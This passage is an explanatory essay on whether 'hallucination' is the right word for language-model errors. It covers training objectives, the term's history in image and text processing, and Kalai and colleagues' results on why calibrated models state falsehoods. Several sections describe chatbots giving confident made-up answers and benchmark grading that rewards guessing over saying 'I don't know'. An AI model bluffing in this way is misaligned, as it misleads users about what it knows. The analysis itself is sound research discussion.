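# Does "hallucination" fit language models that learn by imitating text?

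## What the word hallucination implies and what language models are trained to do

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a fluent, confident statement by a language model that is false or that the material given to the model does not support. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and can write by repeatedly drawing from them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models. The word "hallucination" comes from the study of the mind, where it means an experience of something that is not there. Researchers and journalists widely use it for language models, but some philosophers and computer scientists think they should stop.

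*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test from November 2025 in which ChatGPT was asked what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT wrongly gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude produced the name of an investment fund and DeepSeek produced "Perfect Guard Group Buy", both also wrong. None of the three answers included an "I don't know" or a request for context.

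### The argument against the word

The case against calling such an answer a hallucination rests on three premises.

1. To hallucinate is for a system that represents the world to misfire.
2. Developers train a language model to continue text as people would, not to represent the world.
3. A system built for imitation does not misfire in that way when its imitation turns out to be false.

If all three hold, the PGGB answer is false but is not a hallucination.

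The fullest statement of this view is in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article by the philosophers who wrote the 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit". Their example of hallucination is Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. Macbeth is using his eyes in the normal way, and they are almost always reliable, but this time something has gone wrong. They argue that ChatGPT only produces humanlike text, so its falsehoods are not failed attempts to represent the world: "it never tries to represent the world!" Tshilidzi Marwala draws the same contrast in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'*, writing that an AI "is not perceiving reality in the first place."

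Rehak (2025) goes further in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, claiming that truth is not a relevant criterion for the output of these systems and that, strictly speaking, they cannot "make mistakes". This claim is hard to accept, and the argument against the word "hallucination" doesn't need it. A timetable that lists the wrong trains is wrong even if the printing press worked perfectly. Critics of the word can accept that the PGGB answer is an error and deny only that it is a misperception like Macbeth's.

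Bown makes much the same observation in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong* and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He suggests that it might be better to call everything a language model produces a hallucination, since the model never checks anything against perception. That is consistent, but if the word covers every output, it can't be used to distinguish the PGGB answer from a correct one, which is what most people want it for.

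### Hallucination in people

Premise 1 depends on what hallucination is in people, and philosophers and scientists define it differently. Philosophers usually contrast it with accurate perception and with illusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005). In accurate perception, a person perceives an object as it is. In an illusion, the object is there but appears different from how it is, as when a white wall looks yellow in odd lighting. In a hallucination, the experience seems to the person exactly like perception, but there is no such object. The psychologists Slade and Bentall, quoted in *Synesthesia, at and near its borders*, require an experience that resembles perception, occurs without an appropriate stimulus, has the full force of real perception, and is outside the person's direct control.

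Actual hallucinations vary more than either definition suggests. Dolcini (2025) notes in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* that many are fragmentary or feel less than real, and that many patients know the experience is not genuine. These patients need not believe or say anything false. A human hallucination is therefore an experience, not a false statement. Taken literally, the word would apply to a chatbot only if the chatbot had experiences.

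Few people who use "hallucination" as a technical term mean it literally. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it throughout *Why Language Models Hallucinate* but say that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience." The dispute is about whether the error resembles a hallucination in being a misfire, the feature identified in premise 1.

Neither definition mentions a misfire. The idea comes from the contrast with normal vision, which *Episodic Visual Hallucinations, Inference and Free Energy* describes as remarkably consistent: what a person sees corresponds to what is there, and if one person sees a dog, others will see it too. A misfire need not be an illness. About 13% of adults in the general population hear voices, according to *Synesthesia, at and near its borders*, and hearing them does not correlate significantly with mental disorder.

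Dolcini describes several kinds of explanation for hallucinations. Some scientists attribute them to problems with the senses. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, for example, people who have lost sight see vivid and bizarre images, perhaps because visual areas of the brain become overexcitable when they receive less input. Others attribute hallucinations to a failure to monitor one's own thoughts, so that a person hears inner speech as someone else's voice. A third kind of explanation, called predictive processing, treats all perception as prediction. On this view, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and corrects itself when they deliver something else, and a hallucination arises when the brain gives its predictions too much weight relative to the evidence.

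Predictive processing offers some support for the word "hallucination". On that account, a hallucination comes from the same machinery as accurate perception, running with too little correction from outside, and one could describe the PGGB answer in similar terms. But sensory evidence ordinarily corrects a person's predictions, while a chatbot that answers without a document or a web search has no such source of correction to lose.

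### False of the world or false to a source

Sometimes a chatbot is given something comparable to a stimulus, such as a document to summarise. Besides factual errors, which are false statements about the world, it can then make faithfulness errors, which are statements that the source it was asked to use does not support, even if they are true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the supplied text dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text.

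Researchers disagree on which of these to call hallucination. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) applies the word to plausible text that lacks grounding in accurate information, which would cover the PGGB answer. *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from low factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) gives one reason to separate them: finding a factual error requires an outside authority on the facts, whereas one can judge a hallucination, in the narrower sense, by comparing the response with the evidence the model should have used.

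*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) tries to keep "hallucination" as the single term for all of these cases. It defines hallucination as output that implies claims that are false according to a chosen reference world and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the story, but not if it is the actual London. The paper also describes hallucination as the system's inaccurate internal modelling of the world, which shows up in its output. This directly contradicts premise 3, because it assumes that the system contains a model of the world that can be wrong.

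### How pretraining works

Premise 2 is about training. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the process in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A neural network then takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each possible next token. In their example, the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for".

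Training compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next, then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it would have given that token a higher probability. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. As Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, works out, an outcome that received 0.99 costs 0.01, and one that received 0.01 costs 4.6. Confident misses are expensive. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the penalties for a text add up. Averaged over the training text, they make the cross-entropy loss:

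L(q) = −Σₓ p(x) log q(x)

Here x stands for any possible text, p(x) is x's share of the training text, and q(x) is the probability the model gives x. The formula has no term for whether x is true.

The program writes by sampling, which means it picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. In the textbook's example, "the" has a probability of 0.77 once "all" has been added. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. A model at this stage, before any further training, is called a base model.

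A language model learns much more than grammar by predicting tokens. Jurafsky and Martin point out that it can learn arithmetic from "The square root of 4 is 2" and literary history from a sentence saying that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. In the same way, it can learn to associate professors with men from many sentences that begin "The professor said that he".

### A corpus that is wrong 70% of the time

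A small example shows what the loss rewards. Suppose the sentence "The capital of Australia is ..." occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, ending 700 times in "Sydney", which is false, and 300 times in "Canberra", which is true. Let q be the probability the model gives to "Sydney", with the rest going to "Canberra". The average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

Its slope is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which equals zero when 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, or q = 0.7. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is the minimum. The values below use natural logarithms.

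| Probability of "Sydney" (false) | Probability of "Canberra" (true) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.23 |

The model that is nearly always right has the highest loss in the table, more than five times that of the model that copies the corpus. Sampling from that model yields "Sydney" seven times in ten, and always taking the likeliest token yields it every time. If the proportions in the corpus were reversed, the model with the lowest loss would be mostly truthful. Lopez-Paz points out more generally that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, because improbable things happen and a lie becomes probable once people repeat it often enough.

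Imitation has its own standard. A model that gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.90 would imitate this corpus poorly, while one that gave it 0.70 would imitate the corpus perfectly and still usually write something false. So a false sentence alone is not evidence that the imitation failed.

However, the example leaves out context. A real model bases each prediction on all the text that came before. If "Canberra" appears in atlases and "Sydney" in holiday forums, the model achieves the lowest loss by matching the proportions of the answers in each kind of text. Good imitation therefore requires some sensitivity to which kinds of text tend to be accurate, and later training can use that sensitivity.

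It also leaves out how a network generalises from one sentence to another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the incorrect solutions all followed one false rule and were as common as the correct ones, the models in his main experiments showed no preference for the correct ones. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models favoured it in 72% of the pairs he compared, and at 80% they favoured it in 90%. When the errors were scattered instead of following one rule, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, measured against every error his generator could have produced. Simply copying frequencies would have given 50%.

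Training a model to predict text can thus favour truth slightly when the errors have no pattern to learn, but the training objective does not specifically discourage consistent falsehoods. Krestnikov's results fit the arithmetic above, though he makes no claims about commercial systems, which are far larger.

### Training after pretraining

Most people never use a base model. They use models whose behaviour developers have changed through later stages of training, called post-training, and premise 2 is less secure for these models.

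Jurafsky and Martin describe one method, instruction tuning, which trains the model on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions with suitable answers. The model still imitates text, but the text now includes answers that someone selected, often for being right. If the selected answers all give "Canberra", imitating them means writing "Canberra".

In training on ratings, people or another model compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict those marks, then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the chatbot using the compared pairs, without a reward model. Ratings reward truth only as far as the raters can recognise and prefer it. Even so, Kalai and colleagues cite work in which such methods reduced conspiracy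 theories and common misconceptions in models' answers.

Developers can also use rewards based on automatic checks. A program compares the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This rewards correctness directly, within the limits of what the program checks, but it can also reward bluffing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues find that most of the popular tests developers use to compare their models score answers this way.

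So premise 2 describes a base model well and a finished chatbot only in part. The PGGB answers came from finished chatbots.

### Three meanings of "truth-seeking"

Critics who deny that language models seek the truth may be talking about the goal of training, a mechanism inside the model, or an attitude. The Scientific American article discusses all three. It says that the goal is to make something that sounds good, that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true, and that ChatGPT "cannot care".

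If the goal of training is what counts, the Australian example supports the critics on base models, but post-training weakens their case on chatbots. Premise 3 then also has to assume that the goal of training determines what the trained system does. Human vision suggests otherwise, since natural selection rewarded accurate vision only because it helped our ancestors leave surviving offspring, yet our vision still represents the world. Predicting text might likewise favour representing what the text is about, since most sentences about square roots are correct.

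If a mechanism is what counts, we need to know whether something inside the model tracks how things are. According to the Scientific American article, there is little reason to think that the outputs connect to any internal representation, and Rehak denies that there is one. But Kalai and colleagues cite findings that a model's internal activity carries signals that predict whether its answers are accurate. If those signals amount to representing the world, a false answer can be a misfire, and premise 3 fails even for a model never rewarded for truth. If they do not, premise 3 may hold even for chatbots whose training rewarded correct answers, because such rewards do not guarantee that the model develops any particular mechanism.

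Even if language models do not care at all whether what they say is true, that has little bearing on whether they hallucinate. When Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, the part of him that misfires is his visual system, which does not care about truth either. Indifference to truth does matter a great deal to whether a chatbot "bullshits", because the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit by that indifference.

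The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about mechanism. Settling that claim requires evidence from particular systems and errors, not just a description of the training objective.

### Four questions to ask of each case

1. Did the answer depart from a source or an input? If it did, something was playing the part of a stimulus, and the comparison with perception has more to hold on to. The question about PGGB supplied nothing to depart from except the four letters.

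2. Was the error a departure from the system's usual way of working? Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) answers no for chatbot falsehoods in general, describing them as direct consequences of design and not malfunctions. The program did write the PGGB answer by the same token-by-token procedure that produces correct answers. On the predictive account of perception, though, human hallucinations also come from the ordinary machinery, so a "no" here weakens the comparison without ending it.

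3. Did any stage of training reward truth? For a base model the answer is no, except in so far as true sentences outnumber false ones in the corpus. For a chatbot it depends on the examples, the raters and the checking programs, and on whether "I don't know" could ever earn more than a wrong guess.

4. Did the model hold information that told against its answer? A model might give "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" because nothing in it bears on the matter, or it might carry a signal that the expansion is doubtful and produce the expansion regardless. The wording of the answer is the same either way. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as the probabilities behind the words, the activity inside the network, or whether the answer changes when someone asks again.

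## Invented faces and unfaithful summaries: where the technical word came from

According to premise 1, a hallucination is a misfire in a system that represents the world, which describes Macbeth well. But computer scientists have used the word since the 1980s, at first for two quite different things, one of which was not a failure.

*Why "Hallucination"?* (Pearson, 2024) traces both uses, one of which comes from text processing. In a 1982 report on summarising English texts, John Tait described a flaw in FRUMP, an early text-parsing program. FRUMP sometimes found the content it was set up to look for, regardless of what the text said, and Tait called this "the hallucination of matches". He objected mainly that the program gave no sign of trouble. He thought it would be better for it to produce no analysis and report that it could not process the text.

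The other use comes from image processing. In a 1985 thesis, Eric Mjolsness proposed a neural network for cleaning up images of fingerprints. The network first had to produce clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input, a deliberate stage that Mjolsness called "hallucination".

### Invented pixels

Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, took a similar approach to surveillance footage, in which faces are often only a few pixels wide. Their algorithm can enlarge a face from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128, which means producing 64 pixels for every one in the original. Countless different large images would shrink to the same small one, so the input alone cannot settle which is right. The algorithm chooses the large image G with the lowest cost, which in simplified notation is

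cost(G) = A(G)/2σ² + B(G)/2τ²

A(G) measures how much G, once shrunk, differs from the small image the camera captured. B(G) measures how much the fine detail in G differs from detail copied from photographs of faces. For each spot on the face, the program finds the training photograph that looks most like the input there and copies that photograph's changes in brightness. σ² and τ² stand for how much error the designers expect in the camera image and the copied detail, respectively. The first term represents the evidence, and the second prior knowledge of what faces look like.

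Baker and Kanade tested the algorithm on 100 faces, enlarging each fourfold in both directions. With about 5,000 training images, it beat a standard interpolation method on almost every face. On other pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than interpolation. They wrote that "the additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated." In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), they called their method a "hallucination or recogstruction algorithm", where "recogstruction" combines "recognition" and "reconstruction".

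Premise 1 is false of this use of the word, because the program was meant to invent pixels and would have been useless otherwise. The word still fit, because features such as eyebrows and lips appeared in the output with little evidence for them in the input. Baker and Kanade also noted that although the enlargement adds no new information, people would be much more confident saying whether they had seen the person before if they looked at the larger image.

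### Translations and captions that lost touch with the input

By the late 2010s, language researchers were using "hallucination" for failures. *Electric sheep*, a Language Log post from April 2017, applied it to what Google Translate produced when people typed in nonsense. Google Translate rendered 18 to 24 repetitions of a two-character Thai sequence as "This is how it is supposed to be", then gave something different for 25. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material".

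Meaningful input can also produce such output. In one example from *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls became an English one beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". To find out where these outputs come from, the researchers added 21,000 bad sentence pairs to a training set of 160,000. In the bad pairs, 21 English sentences each appeared 1,000 times as the "translation" of unrelated German sentences. They tested the model on 21 German sentences that were not in its training data. It hallucinated on nine of them, and eight of its outputs copied an English training sentence word for word. A German sentence about an unpleasant situation came out as a football player's remark about a victory. The model's score on ordinary test sentences hardly changed.

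This model had learned from the corrupted data that certain English sentences are often the right answer, regardless of the German input. The researchers called the result a hallucination because the English was unrelated to the German, and they did not need to assume that the training had failed.

Programs that caption photographs have a similar problem. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, counted how often captions mentioned objects that were not in the picture. On a standard test, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions did, depending on the model. One caption put a woman with a mobile phone on a bench that did not exist, and a common automatic measure scored it higher than an accurate caption for the same photograph.

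### Three summaries of one article

The clearest case against premise 1 comes from summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) define a summary as hallucinated if it contains any stretch of words the document does not support. One of their examples is a BBC article about the race for mayor of London. According to the article, Zac Goldsmith won an online primary with 70% of 9,227 votes, his main rival was likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan, and the current mayor was Boris Johnson. Three programs summarised it as follows.

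1. "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election."
2. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan has been chosen as the candidate" for the mayoralty.
3. "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate", in an election that the summary dates to 2016.

The first summary is faithful. The second takes Khan and the office of mayor from the article and combines them wrongly, which Maynez and colleagues call an intrinsic hallucination. The third contains extrinsic hallucinations, which add material that is not in the article. One is the name "Zac Goldwin", which belonged to no Conservative MP. Another is the date, which is correct but still counts as a hallucination because the article does not say the election took place in 2016.

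Anyone can reach these verdicts by comparing the summaries with the article, without knowing whether the second summary came from a neural network, a careless writer or a random process. The standard comes from the person who wants a summary of this article, and the program need not be trying to meet it. In this sense of the word, an output can be a hallucination whether or not the system represents the world.

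Maynez and colleagues then applied the test to 500 BBC articles. Three trained annotators read each article alongside summaries from four systems and one written by a journalist. The figures below are the percentages of summaries containing each kind of hallucination. A summary can contain both.

| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
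| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

By this measure, the journalists' summaries contained hallucinations about as often as the machines' did. This is because the dataset treats the opening sentence of each BBC article as a summary of the rest, and reporters often put facts there that they do not repeat further down. The researchers presumed that those additions were true without checking them. They did check the systems' summaries, and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

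The systems had learned to summarise by giving high probability to the journalists' sentences. Those sentences included details that were not in the article, so systems that imitated them well also added such details, but without the journalists' knowledge of the events. Maynez and colleagues were therefore not surprised to find so many extrinsic hallucinations. Intrinsic ones are harder to explain as imitation, since the systems produced them more than twice as often as the journalists did. Maynez and colleagues attribute the difference to the systems' poor grasp of the document as a whole. This makes intrinsic hallucinations closer to a malfunction, though the definition covers both kinds equally.

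They did not treat every hallucination as a fault, either. In their view, a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is factual. They also wrote that open-ended generation, in which a program continues a text, "requires the model to hallucinate text". So even in this influential paper on hallucination as a problem, they also used the word for a language model's normal operation.

### Chatbots and 333 definitions

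ChatGPT's release in November 2022 introduced the word to a much larger public and changed what it usually meant. People asked chatbots questions without supplying a document, so there was often no source for an answer to be unfaithful to. As *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* recounts, many researchers now use the word for fluent content that is factually wrong. Judging factual error means comparing a statement with the world, which still does not require assuming that the chatbot has an aim. But an answer like the PGGB one lacks the input that made the earlier errors resemble misperception.

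Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, surveyed how researchers defined the word. They searched 14 databases for publications from January 2013 to October 2023 and found 333, out of 3,753 records, that defined the term for language models, either directly or by relying on another paper's definition. They found hardly any definitions outside computer science before ChatGPT, but afterwards medicine, law and other fields produced their own. Definitions differed even within machine translation, where one paper described hallucinations as "fluent but irrelevant", another as "fluent but inadequate" and a third as abnormal and unrelated to the source. Maleki and colleagues concluded that no consistent definition exists, and they listed alternative terms that other researchers prefer, from "fabrication" to "confabulation".

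The review probably understates the variety. It left out face hallucination and similar uses, and the reviewers cut Google Scholar's 17,000 results to 89 so they could read them by hand. They also used ChatGPT 3.5 to extract the key points of each field's definitions, so part of their comparison depends on the kind of system being discussed. The main finding does not depend on that step, because the quoted definitions plainly differ.

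Even the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors has shifted. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic if the faulty material came from the document, whereas later authors call it intrinsic if the output contradicts the document and extrinsic if it merely goes beyond it. In *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, Šekrst (2026) gives the intrinsic example of a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021, when the source says 2019. Under the earlier definition, that error could be extrinsic if the source never mentions 2021.

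The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives a reason for borrowing the word. A hallucination in the psychological sense is hard to tell apart from real perception, and hallucinated text is also hard to spot because it is fluent and seems grounded in a real context. But hallucinated text deceives the reader, while a psychological hallucination may deceive the person who has it. On this rationale too, the word describes how the output seems to an audience, whatever the system that produced it is like.

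### Does it help to call it a technical term?

Defenders of the word can reply that a technical term need not keep its everyday meaning. In physics, someone who holds a heavy box perfectly still does no work on it, and few people call that use of "work" misleading. Karpowicz (2025) takes this position in a note on terminology in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. He uses "hallucination" in "its established technical sense", for outputs that are incorrect, inconsistent or unsupported by the training data, and acknowledges that the clinical sense is different. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* adds that banning or replacing the word is unrealistic because it is now so entrenched.

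If this defence works, premise 1 is false of the technical word, so the argument against using it fails. The history above supports the defence, since researchers have long applied the word without assuming that anything represents the world. But physicists agree on what "work" means, while Maleki and colleagues found no such agreement about "hallucination".

Some papers use more than one definition of hallucination. Later in his paper, Karpowicz defines it as more confidence than the model's components justify, and he allows for a "lucky hallucination" that is correct. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* shifts in a way that matters more for premise 1. Its formal definition covers any output that implies a claim that is false in the chosen reference world. The discussion after it reserves the word for errors that reflect "incorrect beliefs", and treats a model that is uncertain but trained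 to sound confident as a different kind of failure. Suppose a chatbot gives a false expansion of PGGB while its internal signals indicate that the answer is doubtful. This is a hallucination under the formal definition but not under the one in the discussion. The discussion brings back the everyday idea of a mind with a mistaken picture of the world, which the formal definition does not need.

Critics also reply that readers still draw conclusions from the word's ordinary meaning, however researchers define it. Bown argues that calling false answers hallucinations suggests that the chatbot gets its facts right the rest of the time. Pearson likewise objects that the word presents false output as an exception to a general ability to recognise and report what is real. A reader might conclude that the chatbot is usually right, which is true for many questions. A reader might also conclude that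 the chatbot checks its statements against reality and that the check failed this time. This is wrong for a chatbot that answers without looking anything up, and believing it could lead someone to trust an unchecked answer.

It is unclear how many readers make that mistake. Bown and Pearson interpret the word but report no tests of how people understand it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites an audit of 103 papers and a survey of 171 practitioners that found a gap between researchers' definitions and users' experience. Those findings give some support to the worry that people outside the field don't adopt the meaning researchers stipulate, but they do not show what people infer from the word. Pearson rejects the suspicion that the industry invented the word to mislead the public, because researchers were using it decades before there were commercial chatbots.

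### Seeing as controlled hallucination

Unlike the defences so far, a bolder one relies on the comparison with the human mind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls ordinary perception a "controlled hallucination", and the philosopher Andy Clark defends a closely related view. Both are versions of predictive processing, which holds that what a person experiences is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. On this view, a single generative process produces both the experience we call seeing, when the signals keep the guess in line with the surroundings, and the one we call hallucinating, when they don't.

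If that is right, brains produce true and false perceptions by the same process, so critics cannot dismiss the word "hallucination" just because a language model writes true and false sentences by the same process.

Baker and Kanade's cost formula is a simple working example of this idea. It combines evidence with expectation and weights each by its assumed reliability, as predictive theorists think the brain does. When σ², the error expected in the camera image, is increased, the evidence counts for less and the output moves towards detail borrowed from the training photographs. The algorithm is still working as designed, but the face it produces draws more on other people's faces and less on that of the person in front of the camera.

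Rohrbach and colleagues found something like this when they investigated why captioning programs invent objects. They trained one model to predict objects from the photograph alone and another to predict the next word of a caption from the preceding words alone. For a picture of a plate of food, the image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The language model's first choice for the last word of the caption was "fork". The captioning program wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but there was no fork. Among the programs they tested, those that hallucinated more tended to make errors of this kind, which matched what usually goes together in sentences. Predictive theorists explain many human hallucinations the same way, as expectation outweighing the evidence.

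On the opposing view, hallucination is a deviant process. The philosophers in Scientific American rely on this view in their Macbeth example, and predictive theories do not refute it. Even if one process generates both perception and hallucination, a brain that gives its expectations too much weight relative to the evidence is working badly, and "too much" makes sense only by reference to what perception is supposed to achieve.

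A shared process is therefore not enough for the analogy to hold. The system must also have had evidence that it should have used but gave too little weight. The captioning program had a photograph, and the summarising programs had an article. A chatbot that receives only the question about PGGB has nothing comparable. In *Just noise in the neurons*, von Csefalvay makes this objection in general terms, arguing that a language model has no "there" to sense mistakenly, so its error should be called "being wrong". The objection is strong for a chatbot working from its training alone and much weaker for a program whose input includes a photograph. A defender of the analogy could answer that the training text leaves information in the model that can serve as evidence. Whether it does depends on the inner workings of particular models, so the comparison with perception cannot settle it.

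Šekrst raises a different objection, that AI hallucinations do not so far correspond to any mental state or subjective experience. This does not undermine the predictive analogy, which concerns how a system produces its output and does not require the output to feel like anything.

### Dream machines

In December 2023 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the word "hallucination" to everything a language model produces. "Hallucination is all LLMs do," he wrote, using the common abbreviation for large language models. "They are dream machines" (quoted in Willison 2023). On his account, a prompt starts the dream, the model's hazy recollection of its training documents shapes it, and the result is useful most of the time. People call it a "hallucination" only when the result is false, although the model is doing what it always does. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM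 hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports that he contrasted this with a search engine, which is "0% dreaming" and has a creativity problem instead.

This is the image-processing sense of the word again, in which every added pixel is hallucinated, including the correct ones. Pearson thinks the public would understand chatbots better if that sense replaced the current one. It also resembles Seth's "controlled hallucination" without the control. In waking perception, the senses keep correcting the brain's guesses. A prompt sets the topic and style of an answer, but it does little to correct the content unless it includes relevant information. Dreaming is therefore a better comparison than seeing, because a dreamer's brain also generates scenes with little help from the senses.

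If every output is a hallucination, premise 1 is false, because most of those outputs are not misfires. But Karpathy still agreed that there is a problem worth solving. According to Neowin's *Bug or a feature?*, he distinguished the language model from the "LLM Assistant", a more complex system, such as ChatGPT, that contains a language model. He wrote that people really want the assistant not to hallucinate. An assistant is meant to answer questions correctly, among other things, so a false answer can be a failure of the assistant even when the model inside it has worked as usual. His list of remedies included comparing several answers to the same question, estimating the model's uncertainty from its internal activity, and retrieving documents for the model to draw on. Those documents give the assistant a source again, and its answers can be unfaithful to that source in the same way as the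 summary about Sadiq Khan.

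## A stranger's birthday: why accurate imitation still produces false statements

A chatbot that answers without looking anything up relies on its training, which includes little about most people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with an example from May 2025. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

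The paper proves that a base model that fits its training text well will still write false statements, even if every statement in that text is true. These errors therefore don't require bad training text, such as the corpus that usually gave Sydney as the capital of Australia. The paper separately explains why later training fails to remove the errors, and attributes much of this failure to how developers grade their models.

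### Writing statements and judging them

A model that always writes "I don't know", or that only recites random passages from an error-free corpus, never states a falsehood. But such a model predicts new text badly, so pretraining would not favour it. The proof therefore has to show that predicting text well leads to errors.

Kalai and colleagues do this by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns from, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test. The examiner looks up the probability the model gives each item and marks the item "valid" if that probability is above a fixed threshold. For birthdays the threshold is 1/364, because each person has 364 wrong dates, ignoring leap years. The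 theorem is

error rate ≥ 2m − v/w − δ

Here m is the share of test items the model misjudges, v is the largest number of valid answers any question has, w is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and δ measures miscalibration.

The proof separates misjudgements into falsehoods that score above the threshold and truths that score below it. The model writes each high-scoring falsehood at least twice as often as it appears in the test, which gives the 2 in the formula. A calibrated model also writes low-scoring answers about as often as they occur in real text. Few of the low-scoring answers it writes can be true, because each question has at most v valid answers and each low-scoring one has a probability of at most 1/w, so the rest must be false.

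If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the corpus, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold. It therefore classifies every date as invalid, which is right for the false items and wrong for the true ones, so m is 0.5. Two answers count as valid, the true date and "I don't know", so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%. A program that samples from this model will actually write a wrong date 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time.

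This argument applies to any model trained to match the distribution of a body of text, whatever its network design and whether or not it predicts one token at a time.

### Why calibration matters

The bound is only useful if δ is small. δ is the difference between the share of the model's own writing that scores above a threshold and the share of real text that does. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Keeping δ small is a much weaker requirement, because it concerns only one threshold.

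Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave its high-scoring answers too much total probability, reducing those probabilities slightly, all by the same proportion, and raising the rest to keep the total at 100% would lower the cross-entropy loss. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, so it should make this correction if the network is flexible enough. As evidence, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 answering multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning.

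A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would be calibrated, with a δ of zero, but nearly all the statements it generated would be false.

### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate quantities such as how often a model will meet a question that its corpus never answered, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The chance that the next observation is something new is roughly the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once.

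Suppose a tiny corpus mentions Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two private individuals once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so about 20% of further mentions should concern someone new. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Kalai and Vempala used this idea to show that a calibrated model should state falsehoods at least about as often as new facts would turn up.

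The proof holds even if a model perfectly remembers everything in its corpus, including facts that appear only once. Those facts matter because they indicate how much the corpus leaves out.

The 2025 paper extends the result to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". If s is the share of N training examples that are one-offs, then with a probability of at least 99%

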